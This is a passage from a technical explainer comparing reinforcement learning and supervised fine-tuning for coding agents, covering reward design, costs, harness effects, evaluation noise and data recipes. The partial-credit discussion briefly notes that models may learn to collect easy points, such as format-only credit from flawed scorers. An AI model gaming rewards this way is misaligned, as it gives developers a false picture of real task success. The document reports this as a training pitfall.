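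Every action in an attempt gets the same credit, so a pointless command in a passing attempt gets the same +0.86 as the decisive edit. Useful actions become more probable only because they occur more often in passing attempts over thousands of tries.

### Tasks that teach nothing

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, and so is the average reward of the other seven. Every advantage is then 0 − 0 = 0, so the loss is zero and no parameter changes. The same happens when all eight pass. These attempts still use as much computing power as any others.

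If the model passes a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance of such an empty group is (1 − p)⁸ + p⁸. That is 92% when p is 1%, 66% at 5%, 10% at 25%, and under 1% at 50%. RL therefore needs tasks that the model can already solve sometimes. Together AI also tried SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, two other task collections, and saw little improvement, often because every attempt at a task failed. SFT doesn't have this problem because the solutions come from a teacher.

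Newer projects select their tasks accordingly. One is FireFlash, a coding agent that university researchers and others presented in November 2026. Its developers first had the starting model attempt each task at least four times and kept only tasks with a pass rate between 15% and 85%. According to 机器之心's *64张B300、不到5天，FireFlash比肩Fable 5与GPT-6Sol，单任务成本低30倍！* (2026), this reduced the share of empty groups from 48% to 10.2%. The developers also inspected the tasks the model had never solved and found that nearly half were broken rather than hard. Some had tests that rejected correct solutions.

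Partial credit is another remedy. If one failing attempt passes six tests and the rest pass three, their rewards differ and the model can learn from the group. To favor finishing, FireFlash gives a complete solution a reward of 1.5 and an incomplete one at most 0.5. However, a model may learn to collect easy points, and the developers found some scoring programs that gave credit for the output format alone.

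### Six days on 64 processors

DeepSWE trained for six days on 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. Each update used eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, so 512 containers ran in parallel. Across 200 updates, the model made roughly 100,000 attempts. The containers initially overloaded and crashed the software that managed them, so the team had to spread them over a cluster that could grow beyond 1,000 CPU cores.

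The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2%, averaged over 16 runs. It solved 71% of the issues in at least one of those runs. The team reached 59% by having other models choose the best of 16 attempts, but that figure isn't comparable with single-attempt scores.

Together AI gives examples of habits the model developed during training without being directly rewarded for them. The model began checking unusual inputs and running the project's existing tests before submitting. It also used around 2,000 tokens of reasoning to locate a bug but only 100 to 200 for simple steps. These examples are hand-picked, though both habits would plausibly raise the pass rate.

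In one change to the standard algorithm, the team excluded from the loss any attempt that ran out of time, steps or context, even if its code passed the tests. A model might find the right repair early and then edit unrelated files until it reached the limit, and rewarding that attempt would reinforce the unrelated edits along with the repair. In a comparison on the smaller Qwen3-14B, the exclusion prevented or delayed a collapse in reward.

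The team also tried fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on trajectories from Claude models before RL, but 100 RL updates did not improve any of the four resulting models. This result doesn't hold generally, because RL after supervised fine-tuning did improve MiroThinker. OpenThoughts-Agent later tested the same sequence at 8 billion parameters.

### SkyRL-Agent, with the same model and tasks

A few months later, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the training in *SkyRL-Agent*, using the same starting model and the same 4,500 tasks. They wanted to make it cheaper, and much of their work addressed two causes of waste.

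One problem was idle hardware. Each attempt has three stages: starting the container, running the agent and running the tests. Only the second stage needs a graphics processor, so if the software handles a fixed pool of attempts from start to finish, the graphics processors often sit unused while containers start or tests run. Cao and colleagues gave each stage its own queue, so that some containers start while other attempts are running. This kept the graphics processors about 90% busy and made the process 1.55 times as fast.

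The other problem was empty groups. With only a command line, the model left 50 of 64 tasks unsolved, mostly because it couldn't find the relevant code. The researchers added a search tool that uses the structure of the code and suggests what to search for next. They also inserted hints when a call failed or the agent was about to run out of steps. More attempts then succeeded, so more of them provided a training signal.

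For the final test, they removed the search tool and ran all the models in a simple harness with a command line and a file editor:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Updates | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24.4% | – | – |
| DeepSWE | 36.4% | 200 | 9,180 |
| SkyRL-Agent's SA-SWE-32B | 39.4% | 125 | 4,601 |

SA-SWE-32B scored about as well without the search tool as with it, so the tool had helped during training but the model no longer needed it. DeepSWE scored almost six points lower here than in its own harness. A shorter context limit may explain some of the drop, but Together AI found that going beyond 32,000 tokens added at most two points, so most of the drop probably comes from the unfamiliar harness.

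SFT also reached this level. In the same simple harness, SWE-agent-LM-32B scored 38% after training on 5,016 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although it started from a different model. Alibaba's own Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 45.0% as released.

The skill also transferred only weakly to other kinds of tasks. On an early version of Terminal-Bench, SA-SWE-32B solved 16.25% of the tasks and Qwen3-32B solved 13.75%, a difference of two tasks out of 80. SA-SWE-32B gained 1.3 points on a web research test and 1.2 on a website navigation test. The terminal gain was about a sixth of the gain on software issues, and each web gain was less than a tenth of it, though Cao and colleagues call this effective generalization.

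### What makes RL expensive

Unlike SFT, RL needs a working environment for every attempt, and most of its computing power goes into producing attempts instead of learning from them. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a setup with 32 Nvidia B200 processors, of which 24 generate attempts and eight train the model. The setup keeps 672 attempts running at once, each in its own sandbox.

Attempts also differ in length. In FireFlash's training, a single attempt could take three hours and more than a hundred rounds of tool calls. Most processors would sit idle if every update waited for the slowest attempt, so the developers let training continue and accepted attempts from versions of the model up to six updates old. The model being trained would no longer choose each action in those attempts with quite the same probability. To correct for this, the software multiplies each token's weight by the ratio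 of the new probability to the old one, within limits of 0.5 and 2.

The programs that generate attempts and those that train the model compute slightly different probabilities, even with identical parameters. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many blocks of parameters for each token. A rounding difference can change which blocks are used, and training then adjusts parameters that had no part in the action. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had to record which blocks the model used during each attempt and force it to use the same ones in training.

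A single pass-or-fail result reveals less about each action as attempts get longer. *Forge*, an account by the Chinese developer MiniMax of its training system, describes outcomes that depend on thousands of actions and identifies the resulting noise as a cause of instability. Yang and colleagues, for whom a batch of attempts took hundreds of sandbox-hours, first trained with pass-or-fail rewards, but that run never did better than the model it started from. They succeeded after switching to a reward based on the number of tests passed. Pass-or-fail rewards can still work on long tasks. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), where attempts could last up to 200 rounds, training with these rewards raised the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B from about 32% to a peak of 42% on a multilingual version of SWE-bench.

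These costs put RL out of reach for many small teams. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that SFT can match SkyRL-Agent's result at 1/26 of the cost, but it also points out that a student rarely gets much better than its teacher. A model that is already among the best may have no stronger teacher to copy, so RL may be the only way to improve it further.

### RL on a model that is already a strong agent

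Qwen3-32B solved about a quarter of the issues before training, leaving much room for improvement. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash, released in August 2026, is a much stronger starting model. Its model card gives a score of 84.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* ranks it first for general capability among 173 models in its price range.

In October 2026, the company Paper Instruments presented a version with further RL for office work in finance, law, consulting and operations. The reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge marks as met or unmet, because no test suite can check a legal memo. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of writing these criteria with a note to a company's board. A criterion that requires a particular phrase would reject good answers worded differently, and one that requires "a useful forecast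 update" would accept incomplete answers. Paper Instruments instead required the note to separate what the board can approve now from what still needs a lawyer's clearance. All the training tasks were synthetic.

The company's own results show a gain on each of six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 Flash | Ultramarine 1 Flash | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI Knowledge Work (internal) | 52.0 | 59.3 | 7.3 |
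| JobBench | 56.3 | 62.9 | 6.6 |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 4.2 |
| FrontierFinance | 50.7 | 53.3 | 2.6 |
| DiligenceBench | 48.2 | 50.6 | 2.4 |
| AutomationBench | 48.8 | 50.2 | 1.4 |

The average gain is 4.1 points, or 3.4 without the company's internal benchmark, where the gain was largest. Ultramarine also generated 6.5% fewer tokens over the six benchmarks. On the internal benchmark, however, Paper Instruments reports that Ultramarine cost $0.13 per task, compared with $0.10 for GLM-5.3 Flash. The price per token is the same, so Ultramarine seems to have used more tokens there. The company had not yet released the weights.

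Paper Instruments took some of the scores for GLM-5.3 Flash from public figures instead of measuring them itself, and it has built its own harness, Feather. If Ultramarine and GLM-5.3 Flash ran in different harnesses, part of the gain may not come from RL. This effect can be large. FireFlash also started from GLM-5.3 Flash, and before any RL, its developers' harness alone raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 4.4 points over the official result in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. That is more than Ultramarine's average gain, although the benchmarks are different.

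After RL, FireFlash reached 46.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, about level with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Sol. The training took less than five days on 64 B300 processors. DeepSWE, a tenth of the size, was trained on 64 older processors for slightly longer. 机器之心 compares FireFlash's result with GLM-5.3 Flash's official score, so the difference reflects both RL and the harness. A reward for shorter solutions cut the tokens per solved task by 16% without lowering accuracy.

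Yang and colleagues, mainly at Tencent, separate the effects of SFT and RL more clearly. Their starting model, Qwen3.5-122B, solved 43.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. SFT raised this to 49.4%, and RL on 15,000 synthetic terminal tasks added another 14.6 points, or 13 of the 89 tasks, to reach 64.0%. The researchers kept their training tasks separate from the benchmark, but both consist of command-line work with automatic tests, so they match more closely than Ultramarine's training tasks match most of its benchmarks. Their starting model was also much weaker. Even after RL, it scored 20 points below the figure that Z.ai gives for GLM-5.3 Flash before any further training.

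RL can therefore still substantially improve a capable agent when tasks are plentiful, tests are reliable and the model fails about half the time. For a model as strong as GLM-5.3 Flash, the evidence supports a smaller gain of uncertain size. Running the untrained GLM-5.3 Flash in Feather on all six benchmarks would show how much of the 4.1 points came from RL, and would cost a tiny fraction of what the training did.

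## SERA: a coding agent for about $2,000

DeepSWE and SkyRL-Agent each needed thousands of GPU-hours of RL to bring Qwen3-32B to around 40% on SWE-bench Verified. In January 2026, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released SERA, which starts from the same model and beats that score with SFT alone. The team had one researcher, two engineers and two advisers, and started with 32 GPUs. Ai2 (2026) credits most of the work to the researcher.

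The team published its cost per trajectory, the individual runs behind its cost curve and more than 200,000 trajectories, so outsiders can check its calculations. The $2,000 figure is accurate, but the best SERA model costs more.

### SWE-smith's planted bugs

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) made training tasks for coding agents by planting bugs in working code. An agent installed each of 128 Python projects and ran its tests, which left about eight minutes of manual work per project. A language model then rewrote functions badly or undid past changes, and a program made mechanical edits such as deleting a condition.

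The researchers kept a bug only if it made at least one passing test fail, and about half of the candidates did. This produced 50,137 tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of these tasks and solved 36%. The researchers limited repeats of the same task, which left 5,016 trajectories. Training on these raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

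This method can't use a bug that no test catches, so a project with few tests yields few tasks. The SERA team also didn't have enough people to build the testing infrastructure. Dettmers (2026), one of the advisers, recounts that the team planted bugs anyway and accepted a repair if it overlapped by half with the known fix. The hints about where to look were vague, and the teacher model often tidied up the code instead of repairing the bug. The team decided that these cleanups were useful training data too, and stopped planting bugs.

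### Two rollouts and a comparison of lines

A rollout is an agent's complete attempt at a task. SERA's training data comes from pairs of rollouts by a teacher model, either Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air or the larger GLM-4.6.

Suppose the shop from the first section has a function called `format_price`. In the first rollout, the teacher gets the shop's code and a prompt stating that there is a bug related to this function. The bug type, such as missing input checks, is drawn at random from a list of 51. The code actually works, and nobody has planted a bug in it. The teacher reads the function and the surrounding code, then writes an eight-line change that makes a negative price raise an error. Afterwards, the teacher checks whether its change fits the prompt. It rejects about 2% of these rollouts, and the software retries those with a different bug type.

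The teacher then writes up the change as a request, perhaps a complaint that the shop prints negative prices without warning. The teacher is given a real example from SWE-bench Verified to show the format, so the training requests resemble the benchmark's in style. However, Shen and colleagues state that the requests contain nothing about the benchmark's issues or solutions.

In the second rollout, the teacher starts again from the original code with only the written request, and tries to make the same change. Software then compares the two patches, or sets of changed lines, by computing the recall:

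r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

P₁ is the first patch and P₂ is the second. If P₂ reproduces five of the eight lines in P₁, r = 5/8 = 0.625. Shen and colleagues call a trajectory hard-verified if r is 1, soft-verified if r is between 0 and 1, and unverified if r is 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the trajectory in this example would go into the training set.

Recall measures whether the teacher made the same change twice. It doesn't show that the change was a good one, because no tests are run, and a teacher that repeats a mistake exactly gets a perfect score. Correct code with different variable names would lower the score, but adding forty unnecessary lines wouldn't lower it. Across 1,036 evaluations on SWE-bench Verified, Shen and colleagues found that average recall closely tracked the share of issues solved. But each average covers 500 tasks with known repairs, so this result is weak evidence that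 the score of a single trajectory can be trusted.

Because the method needs no tests, it can start from any function. With 51 types of bug, a project with 1,000 functions yields 51,000 different prompts. The team used 121 of SWE-smith's projects. Both rollouts in a pair can be used as training data.

### Results on SWE-bench Verified

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned all of Qwen3-32B's parameters for three epochs on text of up to 32,768 tokens. Many trajectories were longer than that, and the model's score depended on how the team cut them. With 3,000 trajectories from the first rollout, the model scored 40.6% when all of them fitted completely, 37.5% when the team cut long ones at random, and 43.0% when the team chose long ones that almost fitted. Longer trajectories probably come from harder tasks, and the steps cut from the end mostly deal with submitting the work.

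The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified at two context limits, with the standard deviation over three runs where the team measured it:

| Model | Training | 32K tokens | 64K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None (starting model) | 24.4% | – |
| SkyRL-Agent | RL | 39.4% | – |
| DeepSWE | RL | 42.2% | – |
| SERA-32B-GA | 16,000 trajectories from GLM-4.5-Air | 46.6 ± 0.7% | 51.7 ± 1.1% |
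| SERA-32B | 25,224 trajectories from GLM-4.6 | 49.5 ± 1.9% | 54.2 ± 1.4% |
| Devstral-Small-2, 24B | Mistral's own | 50.0 ± 1.3% | 59.1 ± 1.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai's own | 50.5 ± 1.3% | 57.4 ± 0.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai's own | 60.8% | – |

SERA-32B doubled its starting model's score, and with a 32,000-token context it matched Devstral-Small-2, a coding model from Mistral. When the context was doubled to 64,000 tokens, Devstral-Small-2 gained nine points, while SERA-32B, which Shen and colleagues had trained only on shorter text, gained fewer than five. At 256,000 tokens, Devstral-Small-2 reached 68.0%.

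SERA-32B-GA scored four points below its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, and SERA-32B scored eleven points below its teacher, GLM-4.6. GLM-4.6 was a better teacher than the cheaper GLM-4.5-Air only with the largest datasets.

### What $2,000 buys

Shen and colleagues assume a price of $2 per hour for an Nvidia H100. The advertised 40 GPU-days come to 960 hours, or $1,920, and in the paper's cost breakdown this is the price of matching DeepSWE's 42.2%. The measurements behind the cost curve suggest that it buys slightly more. They use GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher, running on the team's own hardware, at $0.187 per trajectory for generation and training together:

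| Trajectories | Score at 32K | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 33.5 ± 0.8% | $75 |
| 750 | 36.4 ± 1.3% | $140 |
| 1,500 | 38.9 ± 1.2% | $280 |
| 3,000 | 39.7 ± 1.6% | $560 |
| 4,200 | 41.8 ± 3.6% | $784 |
| 7,400 | 44.0 ± 1.2% | $1,382 |
| 16,000 | 46.6 ± 0.7% | $2,987 |

By these figures, $2,000 buys about 10,000 trajectories and a score of around 45%. The first 400 trajectories cost $75 and added nine of the 22 points gained, while the last 8,600 cost $1,600 and added fewer than three points. This fits the idea from the previous sections that a small amount of data mostly brings out what a model can already do.

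The 49.5% model cost more. Its 25,224 trajectories from GLM-4.6, at $0.17 each through Z.ai's paid service, come to about $4,300. That may be too low, because all of these trajectories came from second rollouts, and the price seems to leave out the first rollout that each one depends on. Including those would add roughly $2,900. None of these sums includes the cost of approaches the team tried and abandoned.

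The paper's introduction also gives a budget of $9,000 for matching Devstral-Small-2. This figure is an extrapolation from a curve of the form

y = c − a · x⁻ᵇ

where y is the score, x is the cost in thousands of dollars, and c is the score that the model would approach with unlimited spending. The curve fits the measured points well, with an average error of 0.4 points, but it is unreliable beyond them. Elsewhere in the same paper, the cost of matching Devstral-Small-2 is $6,000, $7,000, $15,000, $23,000 or $47,000, depending on the teacher, the way of running it and the appendix. The Decoder's *Allen AI's SERA brings open coding agents to private repos* gives Ai2's launch figure for performance on par with leading industry models as $12,000.

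The estimates vary so much because the curve is nearly flat around that score. In one version, reaching 50.0% costs $15,000 and reaching 50.5% costs $19,000, although the same model's score can easily change by more than half a point between runs. The fitted ceiling c is about 70%, nearly 20 points above the teacher's own score at that context length, and Shen and colleagues report that the model taught by GLM-4.5-Air levels off. A better guide is the measured result at 32,000 tokens, where the $4,300 model already matches Devstral-Small-2 to within the noise.

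### Where the savings come from

Shen and colleagues report that SERA is 26 times cheaper than RL and 57 times cheaper than SWE-smith at equal performance. Both ratios use a cost for SERA that the researchers read off the fitted curve. The last column below uses the closest measured result instead:

| Rival and score to match | Rival's cost | SERA's cost on the curve | Ratio | Ratio at the closest measured point |
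|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyRL-Agent, 39.4% | $9,202 | $352 | 26 | 16 ($560 for 39.7%) |
| SWE-smith, 32.6% | $3,395 | $60 | 57 | 45 ($75 for 33.5%) |

The comparison with SkyRL-Agent is sound as a rough guide, since both projects started from Qwen3-32B and the RL run's 4,601 GPU-hours were reported. However, SkyRL-Agent had no teacher model, while SERA was trained to imitate GLM-4.5-Air, a model with over 100 billion parameters that Z.ai had already trained for agent work. The $352 excludes the cost of that earlier training, but anyone who can download GLM-4.5-Air gets the same saving.

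The comparison with SWE-smith is much less reliable. Shen and colleagues got the 32.6% by training Qwen2.5-32B on SWE-smith's data themselves, whereas Yang, Lieret and colleagues reported 40.2% for their own model. At Shen and colleagues' estimate of $0.52 per trajectory, the 5,016 trajectories behind that model cost about $2,600. SERA's measured results pass 40.2% between $560 and $784, which would make it three to five times cheaper, not 57 times. This is also only an estimate, because the two scores come from different setups.

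Much of the remaining saving comes from the teacher. Shen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on similar amounts of data from each method, keeping only SERA trajectories with a recall of 1:

| Data | Teacher | Trajectories | Score at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,776 | 25.3 ± 0.6% |
| SERA | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,776 | 30.0 ± 1.4% |
| SERA | GLM-4.5-Air | 4,933 | 38.5 ± 1.0% |

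With the same teacher, SERA's method raised the score by about five points. Replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher raised it by more than eight, even though the two models score about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The switch also cut the price per trajectory by almost two-thirds. In another comparison, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the teacher and a 64,000-token context, SERA scored 48.5% and BugPilot, a method that checks its data with tests, scored 49.9%.

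The researchers suspected that GLM-4.5-Air was a better teacher because it writes out its reasoning at greater length. To test this, they trained Qwen3-32B on 4,200 of its trajectories with the reasoning deleted, leaving only the tool calls. The score fell from 41.0% to 23.0%, slightly below that of the untrained Qwen3-32B, so the tool calls alone did not improve the model. Part of the drop may instead have come from training Qwen3-32B not to reason before it acts, as it normally does. The 23.0% comes from a single run, but an 18-point drop is too large to be noise.

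This result helps explain why open-weight teachers are attractive even when closed models are stronger. Developers of closed models often hide the full reasoning, which seems to matter most for training, so their customers can record the tool calls but not the reasoning behind them.

### Whether the data needs checking

Shen and colleagues trained models on data filtered at different recall thresholds, from accepting everything to requiring a recall of 1, and found similar scores at every dataset size up to 7,400 trajectories. Models trained on first-rollout trajectories, which have no earlier rollout to be compared against, did about as well. Because stricter checking had not produced better models, the team trained SERA-32B on unverified data.

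In APIGen's experiments, by contrast, adding examples that had failed its checks lowered the scores. The results probably differ because of the length of the examples. A single function call is either right or wrong, and a model that copies a wrong one learns an error. A coding trajectory contains dozens of steps in which the teacher searches the project, reads files and turns an intention into an edit, and most of these are worth copying even if the final patch is flawed.

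The experiment has two weaknesses. First, a threshold of zero accepts every trajectory, including those that would have passed a stricter check, so the "unverified" sets probably contained many good trajectories. Second, the test for a difference between thresholds gave p = 0.066, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. With only three runs per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from checking.

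The strictest threshold also did not use tests. *SWE-Next* (2026) provides evidence in favor of checking with them. It ran tests before and after 102,582 real changes to software projects, and kept the 2,308 in which more tests passed afterwards and none newly failed. It reports better results with the same number of training trajectories or fewer, and attributes this to the checked tasks. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that checking may start to matter once a model has learned to navigate code and needs to learn to write it correctly, a stage their experiments may not have reached.

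### Training on a single codebase

A company could use the same method on its own code. To test this, Shen and colleagues chose the three largest projects in SWE-bench Verified, which are Django (for websites), Sympy (for algebra) and Sphinx (for documentation). For each one, they generated trajectories from five versions of the code and trained Qwen3-32B on 8,000 of them. They give the cost as $1,300, but at their own price per trajectory, 8,000 would cost about $1,500.

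| Project (issues in the benchmark) | Specialized model, 32K | GLM-4.5-Air, 32K | Specialized model, 64K | GLM-4.5-Air, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django (231) | 52.2 ± 1.6% | 51.2 ± 1.8% | 56.6 ± 0.7% | 58.6 ± 1.4% |
| Sympy (75) | 51.1 ± 1.5% | 48.9 ± 3.1% | 48.0 ± 4.6% | 56.0 ± 1.3% |
| Sphinx (44) | 37.1 ± 7.0% | 43.5 ± 0.6% | 35.6 ± 1.3% | 48.9 ± 2.0% |

At 32,000 tokens, a model less than a third of the teacher's size did about as well as the teacher on Django and Sympy, but the teacher was ahead on all three projects at 64,000 tokens. Ai2's newsletter describes the 32,000-token result as replicating and even exceeding the teacher.

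The evidence that specializing helps at all is stronger. A model trained on 10,000 trajectories from other projects scored 45.6% on Django, 6.6 points below the specialized one. On Sympy the difference was only 2.2 points. Training on 4,000 trajectories from each of the two projects gave 50.1% on Django and 46.2% on Sympy, so combining them lowered both scores by a few points. SWE-smith's experiments suggest that a specialized model loses little of its general ability.

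Two features of the test favor the specialized models. The team tried several filters for removing long edits and long tool outputs, and for each project reported the one that scored best on the benchmark. Without any filter, the scores were 49.9% on Django, 46.7% on Sympy and 32.3% on Sphinx. The projects are also public, so Qwen3-32B had probably seen their code before. The researchers acknowledge that they could not test the method on private code. The starting model would know less about such code, which might make specializing either more or less helpful.

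The approach appeals to companies because their code never has to leave their own machines if they run the teacher model themselves. However, the software that Shen and colleagues released needs a copy of the project on GitHub. Copies in the team's shared account are public, so a company would have to set up its own account. The software supports only Python.

### Dependence on the harness

SERA learned to work in SWE-agent, an open harness with its own tool names and formats. Its performance drops significantly in a different harness, and Shen and colleagues found that even small differences in spacing or in how a tool lists a folder can matter. The model may then get stuck, for example by repeatedly checking an edit it has already made correctly.

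To let people use SERA in Claude Code, the team had to write a program that translates every tool call and result between SERA's format and Claude Code's. The model still tries to call a `submit` tool that doesn't exist in Claude Code, because nearly every trajectory in its training data ended with a `submit` call.

A good harness can also make up for a weak model. In 2024, before the work on SERA, Dettmers took an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters that solved almost nothing on SWE-bench. It often misspelled function names, so Dettmers made the harness look for the closest match, which raised the score to 7%. The score rose to 14% when the harness also closed any tags around tool calls that the model had left open, and further changes of this kind brought it to 24%, about the level of GPT-4o at the time.

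Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how the harness affects stronger models' scores. Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter coding model from Mistral, solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified in a minimal harness that the researchers wrote, and 34.9% in the R2E-Gym harness. DeepSWE, which was trained in R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% there and 31.4% in the minimal harness. Devstral-2's 28.6-point drop between harnesses is larger than the gain that SERA's training gave Qwen3-32B.

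Both of those DeepSWE scores are well below the 42.2% that its developers reported and that Shen and colleagues used as the target for their $2,000 budget. Compared with the lower scores, SERA's measured results were already better at 750 trajectories and a cost of $140, though SERA was tested in a different harness.

Shen and colleagues tested SERA only on SWE-bench Verified, so how well it handles other work is unknown.

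### How many runs a comparison needs

To measure how much identical runs differ, Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models on all 500 issues ten times in each combination of two harnesses and two sampling settings, producing 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token, did not remove this variation, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change which token is most probable. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then worded their plans slightly differently. One run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole folder and solved the issue. Temperature zero also cut DeepSWE's score in R2E-Gym from 34.4% to 19.2%, below the 22.3% that Qwen3-32B scored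 without further training at the same setting.

The number of runs needed to tell two agents apart follows from a standard formula:

n = 2σ² · (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, δ is the true difference in points, and n is the number of runs of each agent. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a typical σ of 1.5 points. At that σ, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs of each agent, and a one-point difference takes 36.

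Shen and colleagues found a similar spread in their own experiments, with a median standard deviation of 1.2 points, and recommend at least three runs. By the formula, three runs are enough to confirm only differences of about three points or more. The effects of the teacher's reasoning, the choice of teacher and specialization on Django are all well above that. But the specialized model leads its teacher on Django by only one point, and confirming that lead would take more than 40 runs of each model.

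Most studies of coding agents report fewer than three runs, and a single run can reverse a conclusion. In SERA's experiment on cutting long trajectories, those with about 95% of their steps intact did better in two of three runs. In the third, those with 92% intact did better by 2.2 points.

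## OpenThoughts-Agent: what broad competence requires

DeepSWE and SERA were trained only on software tasks. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) set out to train one model for many kinds of task, such as searching company filings or configuring a server. Their project, OpenThoughts-Agent, appeared in June 2026 and involved researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and more than 20 other institutions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories, which raised its average score on seven benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%.

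The team ran more than 100 experiments to design that dataset. The experiments may be more useful than the model, because developers of leading models rarely describe their training data. The DeepSeek V4 paper, for example, has more than 50 pages on the model and its training but only two paragraphs on the data.

### Six stages, tested one at a time

The team built the dataset in six steps: collecting tasks, mixing them, rewriting them, filtering them, having a teacher model attempt them, and filtering the resulting trajectories. At each step they ran ablations, comparing several options while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed. For every option, they generated 10,000 trajectories and fine-tuned all of Qwen3-8B's parameters on them for seven epochs. One such run took 160 GPU-hours, so a hundred would take 16,000, well above the 9,200 that DeepSWE's RL training took.

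Three benchmarks decided which option won: Terminal-Bench 2.0, a sample of 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and OpenThoughts-TBLite, a set of 100 terminal tasks designed as a quick substitute for Terminal-Bench. To give the three equal weight, the team ranked the options by an average z-score:

Z = (1/3) · Σ (s − μ) / σ, summed over the three benchmarks

Here s is the option's score on a benchmark, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the options tested at that stage. The table shows plain averages, which are only comparable within a row:

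| Stage | Option ranked first | Average | Alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task source | SWE-smith's planted bugs | 18.8 | AgentTuning's Linux tasks | 2.0 |
| Mixing | Four best sources | 18.2 | Best source alone | 16.7 |
| Rewriting | None | 15.6 | Making tasks harder | 12.3 |
| Task filter | Tasks with GPT-5's longest answers | 17.4 | Random choice | 14.1 |
| Teacher | GLM-4.7 | 18.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 11.9 |
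| Trajectory filter | At least five turns | 19.9 | Removing sub-agent traces | 17.1 |

### The source of the tasks

The choice of tasks mattered most. Across 95 task sources, the score on the SWE-bench sample ranged from 0% to 32.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best source produced 29 successes in 267 attempts, and the worst produced one.

No source was best at everything. Training on SWE-smith's bugs gave the highest SWE-bench score but only 6.4% on Terminal-Bench. Questions from SuperUser, a website where people ask for help with their computers, gave the highest Terminal-Bench score, 10.9%, but only 13.3% on SWE-bench. Questions from a similar site about the cryptocurrency Tezos ranked third overall. The fourth source was a set of synthetic software issues the team had made itself.

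Raoof and colleagues conclude that mixing the top four to eight sources avoids over-specialization, but the evidence at this scale is thin. Training on SWE-smith alone averaged 18.8 in the first experiment and 16.7 in the mixing experiment, where the team apparently repeated the same recipe. That 2.1-point difference is larger than the 1.5-point advantage of mixing. Noise of this size can't explain a 30-point spread between sources, but it makes the exact order near the top unreliable.

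The task-filtering results are also puzzling. Keeping the tasks for which GPT-5 wrote its longest answers raised the average by 3.3 points over random selection, which the team attributes to those tasks being harder. But keeping the tasks with the shortest answers also raised it, by 1.9 points.

### A stronger model was a worse teacher

Five teachers attempted the same mix of tasks in the Terminus 2 harness. The scores below are those of the 8-billion-parameter students:

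| Teacher | SWE-bench sample | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (compressed) | 28.0 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 8.2 |
| GLM-5 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 7.5 |
| GLM-4.6 (compressed) | 26.0 | 17.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the only closed model and the strongest of the five on these benchmarks, but it produced the worst student on all three. GLM-4.7 ranked first as a teacher by z-score, although Kimi K2.5 had a slightly higher plain average, so those two and GLM-5 are best regarded as tied. GLM-5 scores 46.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 32.7% for GLM-4.7, but it was not a better teacher.

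Raoof and colleagues don't explain why GPT-5.3-Codex did so badly as a teacher. Its hidden reasoning may be part of the cause, given how much SERA's student depended on its teacher's reasoning. But that can't be the full explanation, because Terminus 2 requires a written analysis and plan with every command. A very strong model may also solve tasks in so few steps that it demonstrates little checking or recovery from mistakes.

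The trajectory filter offers some indirect support for the second idea. Dropping every trajectory with fewer than five turns produced better student models than the two other filters tested. Longer trajectories also contain more text to learn from, so the team repeated the comparison with both datasets cut to about 145 million tokens. The 9,859 longer trajectories still beat 14,470 randomly chosen ones, by 18.0 to 14.5 on average.

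### From 10,000 trajectories to 100,000

The team then applied the recipe to Qwen3-32B. The 10,000-trajectory scores come from OpenThoughts' *OpenThinkerAgent-32B-SFT-10K*, the model's download page:

| Trajectories | SWE-bench sample | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-32B) | 26.7 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 35.0 | 16.9 |
| 31,600 | 48.0 | 21.2 |
| 100,000 | 55.7 | 26.2 |

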